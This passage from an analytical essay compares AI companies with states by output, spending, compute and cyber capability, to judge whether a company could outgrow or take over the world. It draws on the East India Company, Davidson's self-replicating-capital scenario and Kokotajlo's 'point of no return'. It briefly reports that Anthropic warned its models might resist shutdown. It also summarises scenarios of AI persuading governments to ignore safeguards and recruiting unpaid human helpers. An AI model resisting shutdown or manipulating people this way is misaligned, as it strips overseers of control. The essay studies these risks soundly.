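Market value still indicates how much money a company could raise, which output doesn't. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised 141 billion dollars from investors and still has 131 billion. Few companies with an operating loss could spend on that scale. But Anthropic couldn't buy 1.5 trillion dollars of chips by selling 1.5 trillion dollars of shares, because the share price would fall long before it had sold them all.

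### Spending and net resources

If the purpose is to find out what an actor can buy, as in Christiano's argument from prices, spending is a better measure than value added, because a company decides how to use all the money it pays out, including what it pays its suppliers. The matching figure for a state is its government's budget. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 17.5 billion dollars, an annual rate of 70 billion. Pakistan's federal budget for the year to June 2026 was about 62 billion dollars, and roughly half of it went on interest. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, therefore spends more than Pakistan's federal government, although Pakistan's GDP is dozens of times Anthropic's value added.

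Beckley's formula for net resources, output times output per person, gives absurd results for companies. Alphabet scores about the same as China, because its value added per employee is more than a million dollars (it has about 190,000 employees), while China's GDP per person is about 14,000 dollars. Beckley meant the formula to subtract the cost of running a society, but a company leaves most of that cost to others. Alphabet's staff includes no children, pensioners or unemployed people, and the formula doesn't deduct the cost of the roads, schools, courts and police that governments provide and Alphabet relies on.

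### Three companies and three states

The next table compares three companies with three states. Amounts are in billions of dollars and are for 2025 unless otherwise dated. Output means value added for companies and GDP for states. For states, capital spending means all public and private investment in the country, and the figures are rounded.

| Actor | Output | Capital spending | Military spending | Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
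|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 216 to 242 | 91 | none | 25% owned, 8% used by its AI laboratory |
| Meta | over 90 | 125 to 145, planned for 2026 | none | over 5% owned, 5% used by its AI laboratory |
| Anthropic | 3.5 in nine months of 2026 | mostly rents | none | almost none owned, 6% used |
| United States | 30,800 | 6,500 | 954 | over 70% owned by five companies |
| China | 19,500 | 8,000 | 336 | just over 5% |
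| Pakistan | 410 | 55 | 12 | negligible |

The figure for Meta, which owns Facebook, is a minimum because it leaves out pay and depreciation. It is four times the operating profit of 22.9 billion dollars that Meta (2026) reported for the first quarter of 2026. The table's rows also overlap, because American GDP includes what Alphabet produces in America, and American investment includes Alphabet's data centres there.

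Pakistan has a larger economic output than any of the three companies, but Alphabet and Meta each spend more on capital investment. The companies have no measurable military spending, while Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads. One company owns nearly five times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined.

Expressed as the number of doublings each actor would need to reach half of the world's total, the differences look like this:

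| Actor | By output | By military spending | By AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.9 | 0.6 | none, if its companies count |
| China | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Alphabet | 8 | cannot get there by doubling | 1 |
| Anthropic | 13.6 | cannot get there by doubling | 3, counting rented chips |

The commenter in the 2019 exchange thought most of the growth that needed explaining was between a small AI project and an actor the size of a great power. This is still true of Anthropic if size is measured by output. Anthropic is only two doublings closer to half of world output than the billion-dollar project of 2019 was to half of world income. However, Anthropic is slightly closer than China to having half of the world's computing power, if the chips Anthropic rents are counted.

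### Meta's capital spending and national military budgets

Meta expects to spend between 125 and 145 billion dollars on data centres and other capital in 2026, up from 72.2 billion in 2025 (Gerut 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*). Even the lower figure exceeds India's military spending in 2025. It is more than two and a half times South Korea's military budget and more than ten times Pakistan's. Meta's forecast is 37% to 43% of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending.

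It is fairer to compare companies' capital spending with military equipment purchases than with whole military budgets, which also pay for wages, fuel and food. In the last breakdown it published, for 2017, China said that 41% of its defence budget went on equipment. If that share still holds and applies to SIPRI's total, China bought about $138 billion of military equipment in 2025, which is within the range Meta plans for its capital spending in 2026.

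This means that Meta could afford a large armed force, but not that it has any of the strength such a force would give it. Meta buys chips to recommend posts, place advertisements and train AI models. It couldn't legally buy fighter aircraft and missiles, and the companies that make them sell only to governments and need a licence to export. The argument from prices assumes that anyone with the money can bid, but companies can't bid for most weapons.

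Governments spend little on the kind of research AI companies do. The US government spent 3.3 billion dollars on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024 (Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*). If AI becomes the main source of military strength, comparing today's military budgets leaves out most of the relevant spending.

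### Computing power as a candidate

Computing power could be a natural way to measure both companies and countries. According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley have suggested that investors may begin to rank countries by "Gross Domestic Intelligence", which consists largely of their chips, networks and data centres.

The best public figures on who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch estimates how many AI chips each maker has sold and uses company accounts and analysts' reports to work out who bought them. It counts all chips in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If a Google chip can do 2.3 times as many simple operations per second as an H100, a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, or a quarter of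 the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024.

Computing power has some advantages as a measure. An H100 counts the same whether a company or a ministry owns it, which avoids comparing revenue with GDP. The number of chips also limits how many copies of an AI system an actor can run, which would matter a great deal if those copies could do the work of engineers or officers. And computing power can identify a capable actor whose output is low. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of 2.1 billion dollars. If its staff cost no more per quarter than they did from July to September that year, its value added, without counting research as investment, was below zero. Yet it was one of the leading AI developers, and by the end of the year it was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

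Chip orders are an even earlier sign than the chips themselves. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The public learned this only because the company wanted to sell shares, and a company that stayed private could have kept the figure secret.

One weakness of measuring companies by their chips is that a chip's owner may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google rents out some of its own, including to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025.

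| Developer | H100s or equivalent, best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world's total, that total was about 20 million, and these five developers used only about 30% of it. Google's laboratory used less than a third of what Google owned. The rest ran Google's search engine and advertising or served its customers. Google is therefore far ahead of everyone by ownership, but OpenAI is slightly ahead of Google by use, though the margin of error is large enough to reverse that order.

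The customer who rents a chip decides what it computes, but the owner can switch it off, so neither count is enough to establish who controls it. The customer's control normally matters more, because owners want the rent. The owner's control would matter more if a customer tried to take over the world, provided the owner noticed and was willing to act.

Estimates of China's share also vary. Segal gives it as 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and The Ghana Report cites an earlier Epoch estimate of about 10%. Epoch's figure of just over 5% covers chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Smuggling probably explains little of the gap. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and even if all were H100s, they would be half a percent of the world's total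 at the end of 2025.

A chip count also doesn't measure how well companies use their chips. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the increase came from higher demand, but better software also lets a company get more work out of the same chip. A developer with better algorithms could overtake a rival that has several times as many chips.

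The most serious weakness of computing power as a measure is that it overstates a company's chance of winning when its share is used in the contest function. With m = 1, Google's quarter of the world's computing power would give it a one in four chance against everyone else combined. That is implausibly high, because chips used for tasks such as ranking videos can't coerce anybody. Computing power will measure the ability to take over the world only to the extent that AI can replace soldiers, weapons and factories. At present it is closer to a measure of potential, as steel production was in 1900.

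### Cyber capability outside military budgets

AI developers have one capability that states normally count as military. Their best models are increasingly able to attack and defend computer systems. The companies paid for this capability as part of their ordinary research, so it doesn't appear in any military budget. Measuring their military capacity as zero therefore understates it somewhat.

It is hard to say how much too low the estimate is. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. So a few companies have had these skills for about half a year before anyone else could download a model that matched theirs. After that, any government or criminal group with enough chips can have the same skills. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have their own cyber units, whose abilities are secret,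 so an outsider can't tell whether a company is ahead of them.

Cyber capability is also poorly suited to lasting control. An actor can use it to disrupt an opponent, but defenders with similar models can fix weaknesses before they are exploited, and disrupting people isn't enough to govern them. Cyber capability may matter for measurement mainly because it could give an actor access to resources it doesn't own, in which case counting only what the actor owns would miss the danger.

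Assigning a model's skills to its developer also assumes that the developer controls the model. Anthropic warned investors that its models might resist being shut down, according to the report that Tsai quotes. If that happened, the skills would belong to the model, a separate actor with no financial accounts.

### What a company commands

A measure should count only what an actor controls, which gives companies an advantage over states. A chief executive can move billions of dollars between projects without persuading a parliament. Davidson expects a company to find it easier than a country to refuse sales that would spread its technology, because nobody inside the company is free to make the sale anyway. Control of a company can also be far more concentrated than its ownership, which lets a few people direct money that outside investors supply. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, will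 keep 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board.

A company's employees can quit. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A government can imprison soldiers who desert in wartime, but a company can only offer its staff more money to stay. A company whose AI systems did most of the work would depend less on its staff.

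The larger problem is that a state can take a company's assets or restrict their use. Singh and Reuel list ways governments can weaken AI companies, including fines, antitrust cases, export controls and cutting off access to electricity and chips. None of these requires military force. The United States could stop most of Anthropic's work by ordering the few companies that rent it computers to cut off its access. Governments also take a share of company profits in taxes every year without any dispute.

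In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Segal thinks it did so to punish the company and intimidate others. At the time, the American armed forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in their operations in Iran.

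The case supports both sides. The Pentagon could punish a leading AI developer with an administrative decision, and the company had no comparable way to punish the Pentagon. But the government was relying on a product it had declared a risk, and the designation did not cripple Anthropic, whose customers are mostly private businesses. Its revenue rose from 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 to 17 billion in the third. This growth is weak evidence about whether a company could survive a determined attempt to stop it, because the designation was mild compared with what a government can do in an emergency.

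Courts can limit a government's emergency powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills. The companies won without any force of their own because one part of the state protected them from another. A company's safety from its government therefore depends largely on how united that government is. Segal writes that in China there is little doubt that the Communist Party commands the technology companies.

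A state can also stop a company much more easily than use it. If the American government seized an AI company's data centres, it would have the chips but still need people who know how to train and run the models, and Segal notes that this knowledge is mostly inside the companies. So it would be wrong to count all of the 70% of the world's computing power that American companies own as part of the American government's strength, or as strength that the companies could use against that government.

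Companies have more leverage over smaller states. Segal thinks large technology companies could cut weak states off from computing power or AI models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, which depends on foreign companies' decisions because technology accounted for 17.7% of its GDP in 2024. A company that can't defy the US government may still be able to pressure dozens of other governments, especially if the US supports it.

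### The East India Company

One company, the English East India Company, conquered and ruled a large territory. A royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. For its first century and a half it was mainly a trading company, and by the mid-eighteenth century it was selling around 2 million pounds' worth of Asian goods a year in London.

In 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. He had made a secret agreement with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting at Plassey and became the new ruler. As in Mexico, comparing the number of soldiers would have predicted the wrong winner, because part of the larger army did not fight for its side.

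In 1765, the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, expected a surplus of about 1.65 million pounds a year after the costs of government, nearly as much as the Company's sales had been bringing in. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land for the Company to tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of well over 150,000, and some estimates for 1803 are as high as 260,000. In 1803 its revenue from India was about 13.5 million pounds, roughly a third of what the British government collected in taxes at home, though its expenses were slightly higher than its revenue.

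The East India Company's revenue grew mainly after its conquests, so its accounts before 1757 would have shown only a prosperous trader. Its military strength would have been a better warning, but still a misleading one, because its success also depended on help from the British state. Royal Navy ships and a British army regiment took part in the campaign that led to Plassey.

Neither measure would have predicted that Parliament would bring the Company under control without fighting its army. In 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. The government lent it 1.4 million pounds, and in 1773 Parliament began to regulate how it ran its territories. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament took away its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and ended its trading altogether in 1833. After the great Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown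 took over its territories and its army.

The Company couldn't resist because its charter, directors, shareholders and warehouses were in Britain, as were most of its officers' families. Its army was very strong in India but could do nothing in London. Today's AI companies are in a similar position, except that they have no army anywhere. Singh and Reuel rightly cite the Company as proof that a private actor can take on the powers of a state, but it held those powers only as long as Parliament renewed its charter.

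Parliament's power over the East India Company did little to protect the people of Bengal. Parliament needed 85 years to take full control of the company, and it then kept the empire, so the conquest outlasted the company's independence. If an AI company became strong enough to dominate other countries, its own government's ability to take it over would protect that government, but not necessarily anyone else.

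### One company outgrowing the world

The East India Company had to add territory to grow. Davidson's Forethought essay is mainly about countries, but it ends by sketching how a single company might outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anything.

In his sketch, one company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, pull ahead, and attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, weighted by quality. But output also requires factories, machines and power stations, which belong to many owners. The company would have to acquire more of this physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival catches up.

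Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars, so even a trillion dollars a year would be far too little for the company to buy a comparable amount. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with 1 trillion dollars of such capital and has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it reaches 512 trillion dollars by the end.

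The result depends almost entirely on how fast the capital doubles. The next table keeps his other assumptions, with no growth in anyone else's capital.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Its share of the world's capital | Time needed to reach 400 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 512 trillion | 56% | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | 23 trillion | 5% | 17 months |
| 3 months | 8 trillion | 2% | 26 months |
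| 1 year | 1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |

The margin is narrow even in the first row. If the monopoly lasts eight months instead of nine, the company ends with 256 trillion dollars, or 39%. Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, as in the last row, and said he would bet against monthly doubling that soon.

The starting amount matters much less. A company that began with 145 billion dollars, the top of Meta's range for 2026, would need 11.4 monthly doublings instead of 8.6, so starting with a seventh of the money would delay it by less than three months. Anthropic's cash would nearly cover such a start. However, data centres don't build other data centres, so the company would first have to design and build the self-copying factories that the calculation assumes.

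The calculation also values the new capital at today's prices. If machines can copy themselves every month, they will soon be very cheap, and capital worth 512 trillion dollars at today's prices might be worth much less at the new ones. The important measure is then what the machines can make. This could favour the company, because its factories would be newer and better than most existing ones, or count against it if it had too little farmland, ore or electricity.

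Davidson later added a note saying he had become more optimistic about the company's chances. His estimate that capital would take one year to double assumed AGI. He now thinks the relevant AI is the much more capable kind that would exist after AI systems had rapidly improved their own software, and that capital might then double fast enough. He didn't give a new estimate. The revision makes the first row of the table less implausible, but it relies on a software explosion followed by an industrial one, and nobody has observed either.

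In their discussion of the essay, Davidson raised a further objection to Kokotajlo's view that a company might do this by itself. The company would progress faster with help from existing firms, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and its supplier ASML, but those firms might demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait six months and deal with a rival instead. Kokotajlo thought superhuman AI could find ways around any single supplier. Davidson replied that replacing ASML's factories would take many months, which the company wouldn't have if its monopoly were short.

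Both sides of this argument assume that governments let the company continue. Davidson notes that governments would have strong national security reasons to step in, because the company could convert its factories to making weapons. They could also see the company growing while it still held a small share of the world's capital. After five months of monthly doubling, it would own factories and machines worth $32 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year but only 7% of the world's capital. All of these would be on some state's territory and need land, minerals and power. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

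## Measuring a quantity that can change tenfold in a year

A measure may correctly show which actor will win, but too late for anyone to respond. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that world output probably has this problem, because people may already have lost the chance to prevent a takeover by the time output starts to grow unusually fast.

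### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects our influence to shrink gradually rather than disappear in a single day. The point of no return could come long before anyone notices a takeover, for example when a developer finishes training a dangerous system.

He argues that advances in AI cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of growth, which he defines as world output growing 9% or more a year instead of about 3%. But the two effects may require different AI skills, and each comes some time after the skills it requires. They will happen at about the same time only if both the skills and the delays are similar, and he thinks anyone who expects that should explain why.

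Suppose developers now have AI that can transform industry, and in two years will have AI that can dominate politics. If new products and factories take four years to spread and a political takeover takes one, the point of no return comes in year 3 and the economic boom in year 4. If the same technology spreads through industry in one year instead, the boom comes in year 1, two years before the point of no return.

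Kokotajlo describes eight scenarios in which the point of no return comes before economic growth speeds up, and adds unknown ones as a ninth. In two of them, AI improves too fast for the economy to respond. In another, AI is too expensive to replace many workers but cheap enough to matter politically. His example is a system that effectively controls a political faction and costs a million dollars a day to run, or 365 million dollars a year, which is about three millionths of world output. An AI system might only need to persuade governments to keep ignoring people who want stricter safeguards, and a company or government that dismisses the risk could do the same with weaker AI. Great powers might keep their best AI off the market. AI-written persuasion might leave people much less able to agree on what is true, or somebody might cause a global catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding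 up the world economy.

Kokotajlo did not regard these arguments as conclusive, and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth speeds up. In a later review he still thought the point of no return would probably come first. His list supports this order less well than it supports his weaker claim that the two dates are only loosely connected, because one could write an equally long list of ways for AI to raise output. He anticipated this objection, and replied that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do everything that at least one of the dangerous scenarios requires. But the 30% is a guess, and so is the idea that the dangerous tasks would be among the first 30%.

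### Christiano's four-year doubling

Christiano expects growth to speed up first. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff means the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to transforming the world. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, faster than China's at the height of its boom. He also expects an eight-year doubling, or 9% growth a year, before the first two-year doubling.

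Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that weaker AI systems will already have radically transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. If the most powerful systems could make output double in a year, somewhat worse ones should already have made it grow by, say, 50%. He thinks the gap between the two will probably be years, and that output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

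Kokotajlo's essay did not persuade Christiano. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano said that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products, so they can put each generation of AI to use in the months or years before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Each of them may be right about a different part of the economy. A company can start using a new model within days of its release, but robots have to be built in factories and medicines have to go through trials.

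Even smooth progress in AI might not affect world output until late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into what AI produces and everything else. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output, and everything else grows 3% a year.

| Year | World growth if AI's part triples every year | If it quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
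| 3 | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 6 | 37% | 142% |
| 7 | 78% | 233% |
| 8 | 129% | 279% |

For the first two years, growth in either column would look like an ordinary boom. If AI's part triples every year, a four-year doubling finishes just before the first one-year doubling begins, so Christiano's definition counts the takeoff as slow. If it quadruples, the takeoff counts as fast, although AI's part grows just as smoothly. The definition is also hard to apply in real time, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is complete. An observer could watch for 9% annual growth instead, but in the right-hand column that leaves only about two years before output doubles within a year.

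### Why output might not respond

New technologies can lower growth before they raise it. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation and may at first have reduced output and employment.

Laws can also keep AI out of large parts of the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine unless it is powerful enough to change politics too. The same laws would probably not stop people from using AI for research or war. Kokotajlo later added a similar scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, in which regulation limits AI's economic effects until the AI is powerful enough to get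 around the regulation.

Adjusting output for prices can also hide large gains in what AI can produce. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make and half on things it cannot, such as land. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, goods that used to cost 100 dollars now cost 55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the same goods cost just over 50 dollars, and the money buys about twice as much. The further thousandfold improvement therefore raises measured output by only about a tenth. Real statistics would differ because people would buy more of the cheap goods, but they too give little weight to things that have become almost free.

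Some important activity may involve no payments. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that an AI system might avoid payments because they are traceable, and instead persuade people to work for it without pay. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP would miss this activity.

He thought the market value of the leading AI companies was a significantly better proxy than world output. Market value can at least respond as soon as investors expect AI to matter, but it also changes for other reasons. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), some investors valued Anthropic at about 2 trillion dollars in late October and at 1.5 trillion a week later, after the company had disclosed some of its finances. This drop of a quarter did not reflect an equal drop in the capability of its models.

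### Europe before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is that Europe expanded before world economic growth accelerated. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their fleets and coastal forts dominated the world's oceans. He thinks the rest of the world could by then do little to prevent European domination. Yet world output still seemed to be following its trend since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution started around 1760, and world growth sped up strongly only around 1850. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, as Christiano has suggested, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

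The point of no return may have come later than 1700. By Maddison's estimates, India and China produced nearly half of the world's output in 1700, and Europeans controlled neither. The Mughal emperor had defeated the East India Company in a war only ten years earlier and made it pay an indemnity. Europeans also claimed far more of the Americas than they governed. Kokotajlo's description fits the oceans much better than it fits the largest states.

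Christiano also objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo says he takes the objection seriously. Growth was already unusual by 1700, at least in some countries. Population is a rough guide to output in farming societies, so the table gives estimates of its annual growth rate.

| | 1000 to 1500 | 1500 to 1700 | 1700 to 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
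| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

World population growth doubled after 1500, but Britain's nearly tripled. Growth speeds up in a few places before it speeds up everywhere, so output in the leading country should be a better signal than world output. Kokotajlo has accepted this, though he thinks most of his argument also applies to the leading country. The table also shows how the better signal can fail. Spain, the most successful conqueror of the time, took Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, but its population growth hardly changed. An observer would have had to watch Britain, which then had almost no overseas empire, to see growth speed up.

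The figures are also disputed. The economists Broadberry, Guan and Li dated the gap in income per person between China and north-western Europe to the early eighteenth century. *China’s GDP* finds a serious error in how they estimated the government's part of the Chinese economy, and argues that the gap may date from the sixteenth. If so, an economic signal would have appeared before most of the expansion. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don’t Know How Good We Have It* goes further and says that the numbers behind the familiar graph of long-run growth, flat for centuries and then very steep, do not make sense. Even if the signal existed, the Mughal emperor could not have used it, because no government in 1700 published GDP.

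### How errors grow

Even with better statistics, small errors become large when a quantity grows quickly. A quantity that grows tenfold in a year doubles every 110 days. The time horizon, measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, is one of the few measures of AI that grow that fast and have good records. METR gives AI models software and research tasks, and measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

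METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for AI's time horizon, depending on where the trend starts. The time horizon is a proxy for what AI can do and does not measure anybody's ability to take over the world. But any measure of that ability would have the same problem if the ability changed as fast as Kokotajlo thinks it can.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in six months | In one year | In two years |
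|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4-fold | 17-fold | 300-fold |

Forecasts for two years ahead therefore differ by a factor of more than 20. Part of the difference seems to reflect a real acceleration in progress, but a forecaster still has to guess which trend will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, interprets the update as roughly tenfold growth a year and predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers had been rapidly raising the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and cannot keep doing so once that share is large.

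The doubling time is uncertain even for a single period. METR's 95% range for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, or 21-fold growth over two years instead of 48-fold.

Errors in the level matter less than errors in the growth rate. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. That range spans a factor of 4.3, or about two doublings, which is six months of progress at the fastest rate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact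 of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At the fastest rate, 20% is a month of progress, and a forecaster who uses the wrong doubling time adds another error of that size every few weeks.

### Old figures

Delay causes an error even when the original measurement was exact. If a quantity doubles every *T* days, a figure that is *d* days old is too low by a factor of 2^(d/T). A six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of four at METR's fastest rate and just under two at its slowest.

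Such delays are normal. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity, so it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so the published figures are even further out of date.

A test can also run out of difficult tasks. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated, and METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Past that point, the published result may stay at "more than 16 hours" while the models keep improving. At the fastest rate of improvement, the true value would be 17 times higher a year later. An observer could easily mistake this limit of the test for a limit of the technology. The test reaches its limit when models become unusually capable,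 which is when the measure matters most.

### One company's revenue

Revenue has no such upper limit, and companies can count it exactly. Anthropic is the best example among AI developers because it has published more figures than its rivals. Annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, usually means the latest month's revenue times twelve.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue, billion dollars | Doubling time since the row above |
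|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 1 | |
| End of 2025 | about 9 | 115 days |
| Early March 2026 | over 19 | about 60 days |
| Early April 2026 | over 30 | about 50 days |
| End of July 2026 | over 65 | about 100 days |
| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | about 290 days |

The figures for the end of 2025 and for April come from a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026) attributes the March figure to unnamed sources, and Reuters attributes the July figure to an unnamed source. The latest figure comes from a filing with the American securities regulator, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

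From the start of 2025 to July 2026, revenue doubled about six times. By the end of October it had doubled 6.3 times in 22 months, an average of once every 105 days, or about elevenfold a year. But the pace varied widely. A forecast made in early April by extending the growth since December would have put annualised revenue at about $390 billion by the end of October, nearly five times the actual figure. Using the slower growth of 2025 instead would have given $105 billion, less than a third too high.

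The slowdown was also hard to interpret while it was happening. Revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. If they meant annualised revenue, as seems likely, Anthropic passed their forecast two months early. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calls October's rise startling but notes that the same filing warns growth could slow sharply.

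Annual accounts would have been far less accurate. Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was 4.59 billion dollars, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The public first saw the company's full finances on 26 October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its share sale, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Five days later, its annualised revenue was about 18 times the 2025 total. The prospectus also included the first half of 2026, but doubling that half-year's revenue would still have given an annual rate that was too low by a factor of 2.5.

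Outsiders can't even agree on the current revenue of companies that publish less. PYMNTS put OpenAI's annualised revenue near 50 billion dollars in October. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported nearly 70 billion, also from unnamed sources. The two figures differ by about half a doubling. That is a wide gap for a single company's sales, but it is small compared with the errors in growth rates.

### From 1/100,000 to about 1/1,700

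The commenter in the 2019 exchange put a billion-dollar AI project at about 1/100,000 of world output. World GDP last year was 118 trillion dollars, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about 1/1,500 of that. Its spending, which is closer to what the commenter measured, reached a rate of 70 billion dollars a year in the third quarter, or about 1/1,700 of world GDP. Its value added is only about 1/25,000 of world GDP.

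Measured by spending, a leading AI project has covered about 5.9 of the 15.6 doublings between 1/100,000 and one half in seven years, though the example was DeepMind in 2019 and is Anthropic now. The remaining 9.7 doublings would take 2.8 years at one every 105 days, the average for Anthropic's revenue since the start of 2025, or nearly eight years at the pace from August to October 2026. Neither forecast is very reliable, because a company approaching the size of a large country would run short of customers, electricity, chips and probably political permission.

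This growth, one of the fastest expansions of any company in history, is also a small test of the dispute between Kokotajlo and Christiano. It supports Christiano's claim that AI products can spread very quickly. But even if every dollar of Anthropic's revenue were new output, it would have raised world output by less than 0.1% in 22 months, far too little for an observer who relied on world GDP to notice.

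### Sudden falls

An actor's strength can fall even faster than it grows. It takes time to build chips, hire staff or win over allies, but one decision can take them away. Cortés lost more than 90% of his local fighters in about a week in 1520. A government can seize a company's assets, as Truman seized the steel mills, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer's chips. A developer may have to withdraw its best model because it turns out to be dangerous or a court forbids its sale.

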